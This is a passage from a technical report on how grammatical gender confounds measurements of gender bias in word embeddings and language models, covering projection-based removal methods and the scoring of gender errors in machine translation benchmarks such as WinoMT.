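The choice of test words seems to have caused this. Toney-Wails and Caliskan took them from the Polish version of Project Implicit, a website where people can take Implicit Association Tests, and most of the science words were feminine nouns. This is hard to avoid, because Polish names for sciences usually end in "-a", as in "biologia" and "fizyka" (physics), and nouns with this ending are normally feminine. When Toney-Wails and Caliskan removed the main trace of grammatical gender from the vectors, the result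 moved towards the usual stereotype.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan repeated the test with longer lists of 18 science words and 18 humanities words in each language. The table compares their scores with the number of masculine words in each list. The other words are feminine, except for three neuter humanities words in Polish and one neuter science word in German. A positive score means that men are linked with science, and the score for English was 0.88.

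| Language | Masculine science words | Masculine humanities words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| French | 1 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 1 | 4 | −0.01 |
| Polish | 0 | 3 | −0.26 |
| Spanish | 0 | 4 | −0.32 |

The scores are lowest in the two languages with no masculine science words and highest in German, where the lists are closest to balanced. We would expect this if agreement distorted the test, though five languages are too few to be sure. French and Italian have the same counts but different scores, so something else also affects the scores. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that the strength of the effect also depends on how common each word is.

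Some of the words could easily have been different. The Spanish list has the feminine "computadora" for "computer", while people in Spain usually say the masculine "ordenador". It also contains the masculine noun "periodismo" (journalism) twice. The Polish list has the feminine adjective form "komputerowa", although the noun for "computer", "komputer", is masculine. Such choices would hardly matter in English, but here each one adds a feminine word to the science list or a masculine word to the humanities list.

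The words for people can cause problems too. The German list for women includes the neuter "Mädchen" (girl), and Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan say it is unclear how neuter words affect the measurements.

Grammar may not fully explain the results for Polish and Spanish. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan still found no clear link between men and science in either language after reducing the effect of grammatical gender. They point out that women made up 46% of scientists and engineers in Poland and 47% in Spain in 2021, so the texts may be less stereotyped. But women's share of these jobs doesn't explain the original scores well. It was 21% in Italy, where the score was close to zero, and 39% in France, where the score was 0.30.

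### Comparisons across languages

Several published comparisons share the flaw to some extent. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) translated WEAT into six languages and tested embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Because they knew that gendered words could exaggerate bias, they included both forms when a translation indicated a person's gender, such as German "Freund" and "Freundin" (male and female friend). This helps with words for people, but a word such as "geometry" has only one gender in German, so there is no second form to add.

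The table shows the two tests that compare school or university subjects. A positive score means that the embeddings link men with maths or science and women with the arts. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically reliable.

| Language | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.00 | 0.10* |
| Croatian | 0.72* | 0.13* |
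| Russian | 0.59* | 0.37* |
| German | 0.46* | 0.05* |
| Turkish | −0.88 | 1.72 |

Lauscher and Glavaš concluded from their six tests that German texts seem less biased than texts in other languages. On average, the German effects were 0.64 smaller than the English ones, and more than half of this difference comes from the two tests in the table, where agreement could easily have affected the result. This makes the conclusion doubtful. But German also scored lower than English on tests that have nothing to do with gender, such as whether flowers are more pleasant than insects, so agreement can't explain all the difference.

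Results from short word lists can vary a great deal even when agreement plays no part, so grammar is not always to blame for an odd result. Turkish has no grammatical gender, but its two scores are far apart and have opposite signs. Spanish shows a strong link between men and science here but the reverse in the later study by Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, who used different words and embeddings trained on more text.

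Toney-Wails and Caliskan found that WEAT scores varied more across their seven languages for gender and science (variance 0.45) than for flowers and insects (0.13) or musical instruments and weapons (0.09). They took this as a sign that gender stereotypes differ between cultures while feelings about flowers and weapons are widely shared. This may be true, but four of the seven languages have masculine and feminine nouns, and the Polish result alone shows that grammar accounts for some of the variation.

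Lewis and Lupyan (2020) partly avoided this problem. They measured how strongly men were associated with careers and women with family in word embeddings for 25 languages, and compared the results with Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. When a career or family word had two gendered forms, they compared the masculine form with words for males and the feminine form with words for females. In Spanish, for example, they compared "niños" (boys or children) with "hombre" (man) and "niñas" (girls) with "mujer" (woman). Words such as "oficina" (office, feminine) and "salario" (salary, masculine) have only one form, so agreement could still affect their scores.

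The stronger the association in a language's embeddings, the stronger its speakers' association in the psychological test tended to be, with a correlation of 0.48 for embeddings trained on Wikipedia. This suggests that the embeddings contain real information about stereotypes despite any distortion. Lewis and Lupyan also found no reliable difference in the psychological test between speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender and speakers of the 13 without. So if embeddings for languages with grammatical gender generally score lower on a bias test, the reason is more likely to be grammar than weaker stereotypes among speakers.

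### Paired job titles

Paired job titles offer a better way to compare languages. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan report that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2020) and Yan Chen and colleagues (2021) accounted for grammatical gender by using pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress" in each language.

The invented vectors show why pairing can work. Suppose that people link nursing with women, so that "enfermera" (female nurse) is (0.8, 0.6) and "enfermero" (male nurse) is (−0.8, 0.6). A researcher can compare each title with the word for a person of the same gender:

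cos(enfermera, woman) − cos(enfermero, man) = (0.64 + 0.36) − (0.64 − 0.36) = 0.72

Agreement contributes 0.64 to each similarity, so it cancels out. The remaining 0.72 comes entirely from the social association of nursing with women. Pairing also cancels the effect of the two titles' lexical gender if that effect is equal for both.

In real text, the masculine and feminine forms may not be symmetrical. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan warn that the feminine and masculine traces in the vectors can differ in strength, and if they do, pairing would not remove them completely. Speakers also use the masculine form as a generic in sentences about women, and in some pairs the two forms differ in status.

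Pairing also limits what researchers can study. They can use it to test whether Spanish text links nursing with women, but not whether it links biology with men, because "biología" is feminine and has no masculine counterpart. They could instead compare "biología" with feminine nouns only, such as "literatura" and "filosofía". This would keep agreement roughly constant, but it would exclude masculine nouns such as "baile" (dance) and "dibujo" (drawing), so the remaining words might not represent the arts well.

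## Removing grammatical gender from word vectors

To test nouns that don't come in pairs, such as Spanish "biología" (biology), researchers have tried to remove grammatical gender from the vectors. They can do this by changing either the training text or the finished vectors.

### Changing the text before training

The simplest method is lemmatization, which stops an adjective such as Spanish "alto" (tall) from revealing the noun's gender. According to Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, McCurdy and Serbetçi suggested that lemmatization also reduces social gender bias in the vectors. That is a drawback for anyone trying to measure the bias.

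Gonen and colleagues give two more reasons not to lemmatize everything. The masculine and feminine forms of a word then share a single vector, so nobody can compare "enfermera" with "enfermero" (female and male nurse). Lemmatization also removes endings for number and tense, which usually reflect something real about what a text describes.

Gonen and colleagues therefore changed only part of the training data. The program they used, word2vec, learns a word's vector by pairing the word with each of the words around it, which they call context words. They kept the word itself and either replaced each context word with its dictionary form or gave all context words the same gender. Italian "gita" (trip) normally occurs with "lunga" (long) and "viaggio" (journey) with "lungo". If every adjective in the context becomes feminine, both nouns occur with "lunga".

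To measure success, they returned to the gap in similarity between same-gender and different-gender pairs of nouns. A reduction to the level of the English translations counts as 100%:

reduction = (gap before − gap after) / (gap before − English gap)

In Italian, the gap fell from 0.057 to 0.013, and the English gap is 0.009, which gives 0.044 / 0.048, or 92%.

| Change to the context words | Italian | German |
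|---|---|---|
| all in one gender | 92% (feminine) | 48% (neuter) |
| dictionary forms | 69% | 100% |
| all masculine, without corrections | 35% | 12% |
| dictionary forms, without corrections | 13% | – |

The corrections deal with errors from morphological analyzers, which list a word's dictionary form and grammatical features. "Delle" and "dei" are the feminine and masculine plural of "of the", but the Italian analyzer gave them different dictionary forms, so replacing each word with its dictionary form preserved the gender difference. "Delle" has another masculine counterpart, the rarer "degli", and a program that turns every "delle" into "degli" only gives feminine nouns a new marker. In German, "eine" (a) is nearly always feminine but has a rare masculine reading, so a program that converted words to masculine forms left it unchanged.

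Gonen and colleagues matched dozens of Italian forms by hand with counterparts of similar frequency. They warn that the method needs tools made for each language and that researchers shouldn't trust these tools blindly.

Changing only the words around the nouns nearly eliminated the gap, which is strong evidence that agreement causes most of it. The vectors also matched people's judgements of similarity slightly better. Two feminine words for "bowl" joined the ten words closest to the masculine "vaso" (jar), while the masculine words for "tray" and "cover" dropped out.

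Gonen and colleagues did not test the new vectors for social bias, and their method may be unsuited to such a test. Their list of Italian counterparts includes "lei" (she) and "lui" (he). If every "lui" in the context becomes "lei", words used mostly about men and words used mostly about women will have more similar contexts. The vectors would lose some of the associations that a bias test measures.

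### Subtracting a direction after training

Changing the text means training new vectors, which takes time and a large collection of text. Researchers who want to use published vectors can instead treat grammatical gender as a direction, with feminine nouns towards one end and masculine nouns towards the other. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they can remove it from a word's vector w by projection:

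w′ = w − ⟨w, d⟩d

Here ⟨w, d⟩ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' coordinates, which measures how far w extends along d. The new vector w′ is at right angles to d.

In the invented example, the first coordinate reflects agreement and the second social association, so d is (1, 0). The feminine noun that people link with men is (0.8, −0.6), and ⟨w, d⟩ is 0.8:

w′ = (0.8, −0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, −0.6)

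Cosine similarity ignores length, so this vector counts as (0, −1). Its similarity is −0.6 to "woman", which is (0.8, 0.6), and 0.6 to "man", which is (−0.8, −0.6):

s = −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2

The noun scored +0.56 towards women before the projection and now scores towards men, in line with the stereotype. The projection also corrects the full test, where every arts noun now scores +1.2 and every science noun −1.2, whatever its grammatical gender. The effect size is therefore 2.00 for any mix of feminine and masculine nouns.

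With real vectors, researchers have to estimate d, and the direction given by pairs such as "he" and "she" is a poor estimate. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used that direction in a method for English. When Gonen and colleagues applied the method to Italian nouns for things, the nouns no longer differed along that direction, but the gap in similarity shrank by only 17%.

The invented example shows how this can happen. The direction from "man" to "woman" is (0.8, 0.6), and removing it from the noun's vector leaves about (0.58, −0.77). The noun is now equally similar to "woman" and "man", so it scores zero and the stereotype is no longer visible. But most of the agreement coordinate remains, so the noun still resembles other feminine nouns.

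### Separate directions for grammar and meaning

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated two gender directions in Spanish and French word vectors. They took the first from pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man) and called it semantic gender, roughly what this report calls lexical gender. They took the second, for grammatical gender, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, most of which, like the word for "water", have no counterpart in the other gender. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. This direction predicted the gender of 92% of Spanish nouns and 83% of French ones.

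The cosine similarity of the two directions was 0.389, so they overlap but are far from identical. Zhou and colleagues then removed the grammatical direction d from the direction for people, p, and left the words unchanged:

p′ = p − ⟨p, d⟩d

If a score uses only inner products, this has the same effect as removing d from every word vector w, because ⟨w, p′⟩ = ⟨w′, p⟩. The vectors w still encode grammatical gender, which a program needs to choose between "bueno" and "buena" (good).

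Spanish nouns for things, such as those for "map" and "spoon", lay close to zero along the new direction. Feminine job titles were further towards the female end than masculine titles were towards the male end. Zhou and colleagues count this as bias, but some of it may arise simply because masculine titles also serve as generics, which should make them less strongly male even for jobs without a stereotype.

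To correct the imbalance, Zhou and colleagues moved the two forms of each title to equal distances from the middle. The measured difference fell from 3.69 to 0.31 for 58 Spanish titles and from 2.34 to 0.24 for 23 French ones. This is expected because the method makes the titles symmetrical by design.

A translation task is a more independent test. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine "buena", a program should find "doctora". A program that always ranks the right word first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The original Spanish vectors scored 0.69 for masculine titles and 0.21 for feminine ones. The most effective correction, which also reduced bias in the English vectors, raised the feminine score to 0.35 and lowered the masculine score to 0.64, which still left a large gap.

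Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025), in *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, removed the grammatical gender direction from the word vectors and from the direction representing people's gender. To define the latter, they chose pairs such as "she" and "he" in which, for at least 75% of occupations, the feminine word was closer to the feminine job title and the masculine word to the masculine one. Grammatical agreement alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that a pair reflects ideas about women and men.

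### Repeated projection in five languages

A single projection often leaves part of the information behind. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that several directions may each carry some of it, so a new classifier can often still tell the groups apart. The paper proposes training a classifier, removing the direction it uses, and repeating this with new classifiers until they do no better than chance.

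Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan removed grammatical gender from word vectors in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish. They trained classifiers on 6,000 nouns from annotated texts, after using word lists to exclude nouns for people and animals. The first classifiers identified the gender of more than 96% of the nouns. Average accuracy was still 75% after one projection, and close to 50%, no better than guessing, after about 15.

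They then repeated two WEATs, one for science and humanities and one for career and family, the second of which uses women's and men's first names. They also tested whether feminine nouns for things were still closer to words for women than masculine nouns were. The table gives the effect sizes before and after removal. An asterisk marks final scores that are statistically significant.

| Language | Science | Career | Nouns for things |
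|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.50 → 0.69* | 0.85 → 0.91* | 1.55 → 0.30 |
| French | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14* | 1.82 → 0.40 |
| Italian | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91* | 1.79 → 0.58 |
| Spanish | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52* | 1.83 → 1.23* |
| Polish | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91* | 1.85 → 1.34* |

All ten stereotype scores rose, by 0.24 on average. The increase makes sense for science because the shortage of masculine nouns in the science lists had lowered those scores. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan note that removing grammatical gender won't always raise scores, since the effect depends partly on the mix of grammatical genders in the lists.

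Only German has a significant final score for science. The Italian increase looks large but could be due to chance, which would produce a score above 0.35 about 15% of the time. The Spanish and Polish scores are close to zero, so the original link between women and science has mostly disappeared without the usual stereotype replacing it. The evidence for the career stereotype is much stronger, with significant scores in all five languages.

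The last column shows that a strong grammatical signal remains in Spanish and Polish, even though the classifiers could no longer identify a noun's gender. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that a method that assumes two genders may be too simple for Polish, which also has a neuter and makes different distinctions in the plural. This can't explain the Spanish result, because Spanish nouns have only two genders.

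Part of the explanation may be that the effect size is the difference in scores divided by their standard deviation. A difference of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.11 gives an effect size of 1.8. If removal cut the difference to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.015, the effect size would still be 1.3, although only a tenth of the difference remained.

The languages rank differently when Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan calculate how far the gap in similarity moved towards the English level: 61% in Italian, 53% in French, 40% in Spanish, 36% in Polish and only 21% in German, the language with the weakest remaining signal in the table. Success therefore depends heavily on the measure. The reductions are also smaller than those Gonen and colleagues achieved by changing the text, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different vectors.

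### Other reasons why the scores could rise

Each projection removes one dimension from the vectors, which can change the results even if that dimension has nothing to do with gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tests this on English vectors by comparing repeated projection with a single projection along the line between the average of words close to "she" and the average of words close to "he". The single projection was enough to reduce a classifier to guessing, while the repeated method needed 14 projections.

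The single projection works well because it makes the two averages identical. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages and d points along μ₁ − μ₂, then

μ₁′ − μ₂′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) − ⟨μ₁ − μ₂, d⟩d = 0

The repeated method uses the classifier's boundary, which depends mainly on the words nearest to it, so one round can leave the averages apart.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that 35 rounds of repeated projection improved the vectors' match with human similarity judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. One targeted projection followed by 34 in random directions improved it to 0.478 on average, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. This combination also changed WEAT scores in much the same way as the repeated method, while random projections alone slightly raised most WEAT scores.

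Some of the increase in the five languages could have the same cause, and the Polish results give some reason to suspect this. The score for whether flowers are more pleasant than insects rose from 1.00 to 1.34, and the score for musical instruments and weapons rose from 0.71 to 1.19. Both rose more than the score for gender and science. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan see these increases as a sign of better vectors, which is possible, since agreement can distort any comparison between nouns. In the other four languages these scores changed by no more than 0.07, so a general side effect is less likely there. Removing the same number of random directions would be a good way to check.

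The projections also changed the vectors of words for people. In the invented example, removing agreement from "woman" and "man" as well as from the noun would give a score of −2.00 instead of −1.2. A score further from zero after removal may therefore partly reflect changes to the vectors of the comparison words.

### Checking the scores against a psychological test

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan judged their final scores by comparing them with results from the Implicit Association Test. They expected only the direction to match, not the size, and it did in eight of the ten cases. Two of those eight scores, for science in French and Italian, are not statistically reliable.

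This standard is doubtful because the psychological results all pointed towards the stereotype, so any procedure that raises the scores will seem to make them more accurate, whether or not it removes grammatical gender. The sizes don't match well either. Of the five languages, Polish has the strongest association between men and science in the psychological test (0.49) but the lowest final score in the vectors.

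The psychological test also measures individuals, while the vectors reflect what many other people have written, so the two can differ without either being wrong. A better test would be to add sentences with a known stereotype to the training text and see which method recovers it.

### Models that give a word many vectors

The methods described so far apply to embeddings with a single vector for each word, but many language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. Xiao and Li extended the removal of grammatical gender to such models in June 2026. They used BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R for both languages.

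Xiao and Li used a language model to generate common nouns for things, then removed unsuitable ones by hand. This left 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns, half masculine and half feminine. They put each noun into ten short, neutral sentence templates, such as one in which a text mentions the thing, and also collected sentences from Wikipedia.

The templates should keep social associations out of the estimated direction. Suppose a researcher in the invented example estimates the direction of agreement as (0.96, 0.28) when it is really (1, 0). The noun that people link with men then scores −0.70 after projection instead of −1.2, so a small error in the direction hides much of the stereotype.

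Xiao and Li compared three estimates of the direction: the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors, LDA, and a linear classifier. They measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things each one removed (R), and how much of the gap between paired job titles it preserved (P). They used 100 pairs of titles in each language, such as "actor" and "actriz" (actor and actress). The overall score T is high only if both R and P are high:

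R = 1 − gap after / gap before (nouns for things)

P = gap after / gap before (job titles)

T = 2RP / (R + P)

| Estimate of the direction | R | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference between averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| linear classifier | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

The difference between averages did best, which agrees with the English results of Haghighatkhah and colleagues. But the gap seems to be the distance between the two groups' averages. If so, this method has an advantage on R because it removes exactly that distance. Xiao and Li tested each direction on nouns they hadn't used to estimate it, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the high R. Still, a high R doesn't show that the gender of individual nouns has disappeared.

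Xiao and Li conclude that the templates give the purest grammatical direction. R was higher with templates than with Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations, but by at most 0.016, and T was higher in only three. They also tried giving less weight to nouns that leaned towards words for women or men, but this never raised T by more than 0.006.

They describe the gap inconsistently. In one passage they measure it along the direction they have just removed, where nothing remains, so R would always be 1 and P always 0. Elsewhere they define it along a direction based on words for women and men, and only this definition fits their results.

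P also combines two kinds of gender. "Actor" and "actriz" differ in both grammatical and lexical gender, so a high P may mean that a method preserved the lexical gender of the titles or that it failed to remove their grammatical gender. LDA has the highest P and the lowest R, perhaps only because it removes the least.

### Words for people

Spanish "tía" (aunt) is feminine in grammar and female in meaning. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who worked only on English, doubt that projection can separate the two in languages with grammatical gender, because words with the same lexical gender almost always have the same grammatical gender. If a projection removes both, a program may lose the information that an aunt is a woman.

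Zhou and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.389 between the direction for grammatical gender and the direction for people's gender. Removing the first therefore takes away 0.389², or 15%, of the second's squared length, which suggests that most of the meaning remains after one projection. About 15 projections could remove much more.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan checked for such damage with analogies like "man is to woman as nephew is to niece". Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to three percentage points. But the accuracy figures also included analogies about capital cities, so better results for cities could hide worse ones for family words.

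Their terms also make it harder to see what the method should preserve. They use "semantic gender" for both stereotypes and what they call gender identity, but their example of gender identity, the difference between a rooster and a hen, is lexical gender. A method could preserve "hen" as a female word while weakening a stereotype about nurses, or the reverse, so lexical gender and stereotypes need separate tests.

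In larger models, removing grammatical gender could affect other grammatical properties. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) split the internal states of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. "Masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical properties. This overlap is plausible because many words, such as French "il" (he), express both. Suppressing the masculine features might also make a model worse at distinguishing singular from plural.

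Removing grammatical gender from one language's word vectors might affect other languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found a feature that was among the most influential for gender in all 15 gender-marking languages they tested. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) found that languages share some, but not all, of their gender directions.

What looks like grammatical gender in a model may partly be meaning. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested how well mBERT's information about gender in one language predicts gender in another. Prediction worked best between languages with similar genders, even when the languages were unrelated. Schröter and Basirat attribute this mainly to shared aspects of meaning. The information was also easier to extract from the model's higher layers. Xiao and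 Li used only the final layer, so their grammatical direction may include some of this meaning.

### Neuter nouns and curved boundaries

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan estimated the grammatical direction from only masculine and feminine nouns, although German and Polish also have neuter nouns. Removing the difference between masculine and feminine doesn't necessarily remove either one's difference from neuter. The single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues extends naturally to this case by using one direction fewer than the number of groups. German would need two directions, for example from neuter to feminine and from neuter to masculine.

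All these projections remove only the differences that a straight boundary can detect, so a curved boundary may still separate the groups. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues had reduced a linear classifier to guessing, a small neural network still identified the gender group of 81.6% of words. After 35 rounds of the repeated method, the figure was 85.0%. However, *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) reports that linear projection seems to work well in practice even when a non-linear program uses the vectors afterwards.

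How much the remaining information matters depends on how the vectors are used. WEAT compares average cosine similarities, so it probably picks up little of the information that only a curved boundary can detect. The neural networks in a translation program could use this information, but the program needs the gender of Spanish nouns anyway to choose between "el" and "la".

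## Gender errors and their scoring in machine translation

A program that translates "the" into Spanish has to choose between "el" and "la". For "the table", the noun determines the choice, because "mesa" (table) is always feminine. But "the doctor" can be either "el doctor" or "la doctora", and the English text may not indicate which is correct.

Translating into English from a language without gendered pronouns causes a similar problem. The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" means that somebody is a doctor, and "o" can refer to a woman or a man. A translator into English has to write "he", "she" or "they".

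| | "The doctor is here" into Spanish | "O bir doktor" into English |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the source | grammatical, lexical and referential gender | grammatical, lexical and referential gender |
| Required by the target language | a grammatical gender for the article and noun | a pronoun, usually "he" or "she" |
| Supplied by the translation | "la doctora": all three; "el doctor": grammatical gender, and referential gender unless readers take it as generic | referential gender |
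| Likely basis for the choice | social gender, or how common each form is | social gender, or how common each pronoun is |

When the source text doesn't specify a person's gender, translation programs mostly choose "he". *Translate With Care* (2025) tested sentences where either "he" or "she" would be a biased guess. Google Translate wrote "he" in 75% of them and "she" in 19%. In a smaller test set, GPT-4 used a neutral pronoun for only 2.5% of such sentences. A version of the translation model mBART trained on the same kind of sentence used a neutral pronoun 93% of the time. Training can evidently change the default, but using "they" more often is an improvement only if the program still writes "she" when the text makes clear that the person is a woman.

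Often the source gives the person's gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure", "her" refers to the doctor, so the Spanish translation "el doctor" contradicts the source. This is misgendering, which Kotek and colleagues distinguish from gendering, or assigning a gender that the text doesn't give. The best-known test of translation programs mainly measures misgendering.

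### How WinoMT scores a translation

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built this test, WinoMT, by joining the coreference tests Winogender and WinoBias. It has 3,888 English sentences, nearly all with a "he" or "she" that refers to one of two people. The scoring has four steps:

1. A program translates the sentence, for example with "el doctor" for the doctor and "la enfermera" for the nurse.
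2. A second program aligns the words, which means that it matches each English word with its translation. It matches "doctor" with "doctor".
3. A third program reads the gender of the translated noun from its form and article. "El doctor" is masculine.
4. The scorer compares this with the English pronoun. "Her" calls for a feminine noun, so the translation counts as an error.

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the two match. Stanovsky and colleagues also report how much better a program does on men than on women, and how much better it does when the person's gender fits the stereotype of the job. They describe the second figure as a difference in F1 scores, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that their code uses accuracy.

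WinoMT needs no human translation for comparison, so researchers can extend it to new languages fairly easily. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish. However, WinoMT can't measure other aspects of translation quality, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes.

Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples from every system and language. The speakers agreed with the automatic scoring 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time. Because they were marking the gender of the person's noun in the translated sentence, their agreement is good evidence that the software identifies the noun's gender correctly, but weaker evidence that the noun's gender shows what the translation conveys about the person's gender.

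### When a correct translation counts as an error

Step 3 reads grammatical gender, and step 4 compares it with referential gender. This works for "doctor" and "doctora", where the noun changes with the person, but fails for an epicene noun such as "víctima" (victim), which is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender.

A good Spanish translation of "The paramedic helped the victim because he was bleeding" is "El paramédico ayudó a la víctima porque sangraba." WinoMT's method would align "victim" with "víctima", classify it as feminine, compare it with "he" and record an error. If the English had "she", the same Spanish sentence would count as correct. The translation no longer shows that the victim is a man, since Spanish drops the pronoun here, but it doesn't describe him as a woman.

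Some nouns have only one form, whatever the person's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues mention Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and French "soldat" (soldier), which they say have no feminine. A program that uses the only available word for a woman soldier is therefore scored as making an error.

Russian is probably affected most, because with hybrid nouns such as "vrač" (doctor) the verb may be the only sign that the person is a woman. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, found a translation program that combined the masculine noun for "courier" with either a masculine or a feminine form of "thanked". A scorer that checks only the noun can't tell these translations apart. It would also reward the feminine "vračicha", which Russian speakers consider rude.

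WinoMT also contains 240 sentences with "they", which neither a masculine nor a feminine noun can match. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compares six models. For all six, the overall accuracy agrees with the separate figures for men and women only if practically none of the "they" sentences counts as correct. Under that scoring, a program that translated every "he" and "she" perfectly but always chose a gendered noun would score 94%, and one that always used the masculine would score 47%.

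WinoMT also counts it as an error if the software finds no gender. This happened in 9% to 13% of the sentences that Manna and colleagues translated into Italian with three of these models. The cause may be a bad translation, a failed alignment or a form that doesn't show gender, such as the article "l'", which Italian and French use with both masculine and feminine nouns.

Another test, MuST-SHE, by contrast, leaves out words for which the program produced neither of the expected forms. By this measure, a speech translation model in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) got 77% to 81% of feminine words right in Spanish, French and Italian, and 91% to 94% of masculine ones. These percentages are not directly comparable with WinoMT's. Differences like this are a good reason to want the unified framework that Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues called for in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021),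 where they complained that the field lacked cohesion.

### Scores in 2019 and since

In the first results, accuracy for four commercial systems ranged from 29% (SYSTRAN into Ukrainian) to 74% (Microsoft Translator into German), and most scores were close to what guessing or always choosing the masculine would give. Every system did better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype. All also did better on men than on women, except Microsoft Translator into German, which showed no gap.

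Stanovsky and colleagues then put the word "pretty" before nouns referring to women and "handsome" before nouns referring to men. Google's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. The adjectives added no information to what the pronoun already provided. A stereotype about looks partly cancelled one about jobs, which is strong evidence that social gender was influencing the translations.

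Kappl wrote a German version with 288 sentences in 2025. German marks the person's gender in the noun as well as the pronoun, so errors are hard to excuse. Google Translate still translated "die Managerin" (the female manager) as the masculine Spanish "el gerente". The table compares Google's original scores for translation from English with Kappl's results for Google and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model.

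| Translation into | Google, from English (2019) | Google, from German (2025) | GPT-4o-mini, from German (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 66.8% | 95.8% |
| French | 63.6% | 64.2% | 89.4% |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 55.2% | 83.3% |
| Italian | 39.6% | 52.0% | 75.5% |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 46.5% | 69.6% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 42.7% | 55.4% |

The two Google columns come from different tests, so the difference between them may not be progress. The two German columns are comparable, and the language model does much better in every language. If a system translates German into Spanish through English, "Managerin" becomes "manager" and the gender is lost. This could explain some of Google's errors, but Kappl didn't test it.

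Kappl suggests that GPT-4o-mini did badly in Russian because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia and may lack Russian data. But Russian was the worst language for five of the six systems, including three from companies other than Google and OpenAI. Nouns like "vrač" are a likelier explanation for at least part of the low scores.

Manna and colleagues tested three open models of the same size on English-to-Italian translation: Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 further trained on translations) and TowerInstruct (TowerBase trained to follow instructions). They added two measures. One uses two sentences that differ only in whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", and counts a job title as correct only if the model gets it right in both. The other replaces the pronoun with "they" and counts how often the model makes the job title masculine.

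| Model | Accuracy | Men | Women | Right for both "he" and "she" | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The paired measure is the most informative because a program that makes every librarian a woman and every mechanic a man scores zero on it, even though it gets half of the sentences right without ever using the pronoun. By this measure, Llama 2 used the pronoun for about one job in eight. Training on instructions raised the score a great deal, but training on more translations didn't raise it.

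The older translation model mBART scored 60.9% overall and 38.5% on the paired measure, slightly better than TowerInstruct. So a language model isn't automatically better at this than a program designed for translation. But the three models Manna and colleagues tested are all small and dated, and much stronger ones now exist.

### Errors and guesses

*Gender Disambiguation* counts guesses separately by changing the pronoun to "they". *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) does so by labelling each person in a text, using a set of annotation rules for English sentences and their Italian translations.

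Annotators tag each English word for a person as M, F or A (ambiguous), according to what the context reveals. Rescigno and colleagues call this semantic gender, but it is close to referential gender as this report uses the term. "I", "you", "parent" and names are normally A, except the names of well-known public figures whose gender is documented.

In Italian, annotators tag only words whose form shows a gender. "Reattive" (overreacting) gets an F, while "sensibili" (sensitive) gets no tag because its form is the same for women and men. Masculine forms always get an M, even when they could be generic. A number links each Italian tag to the person in the English sentence.

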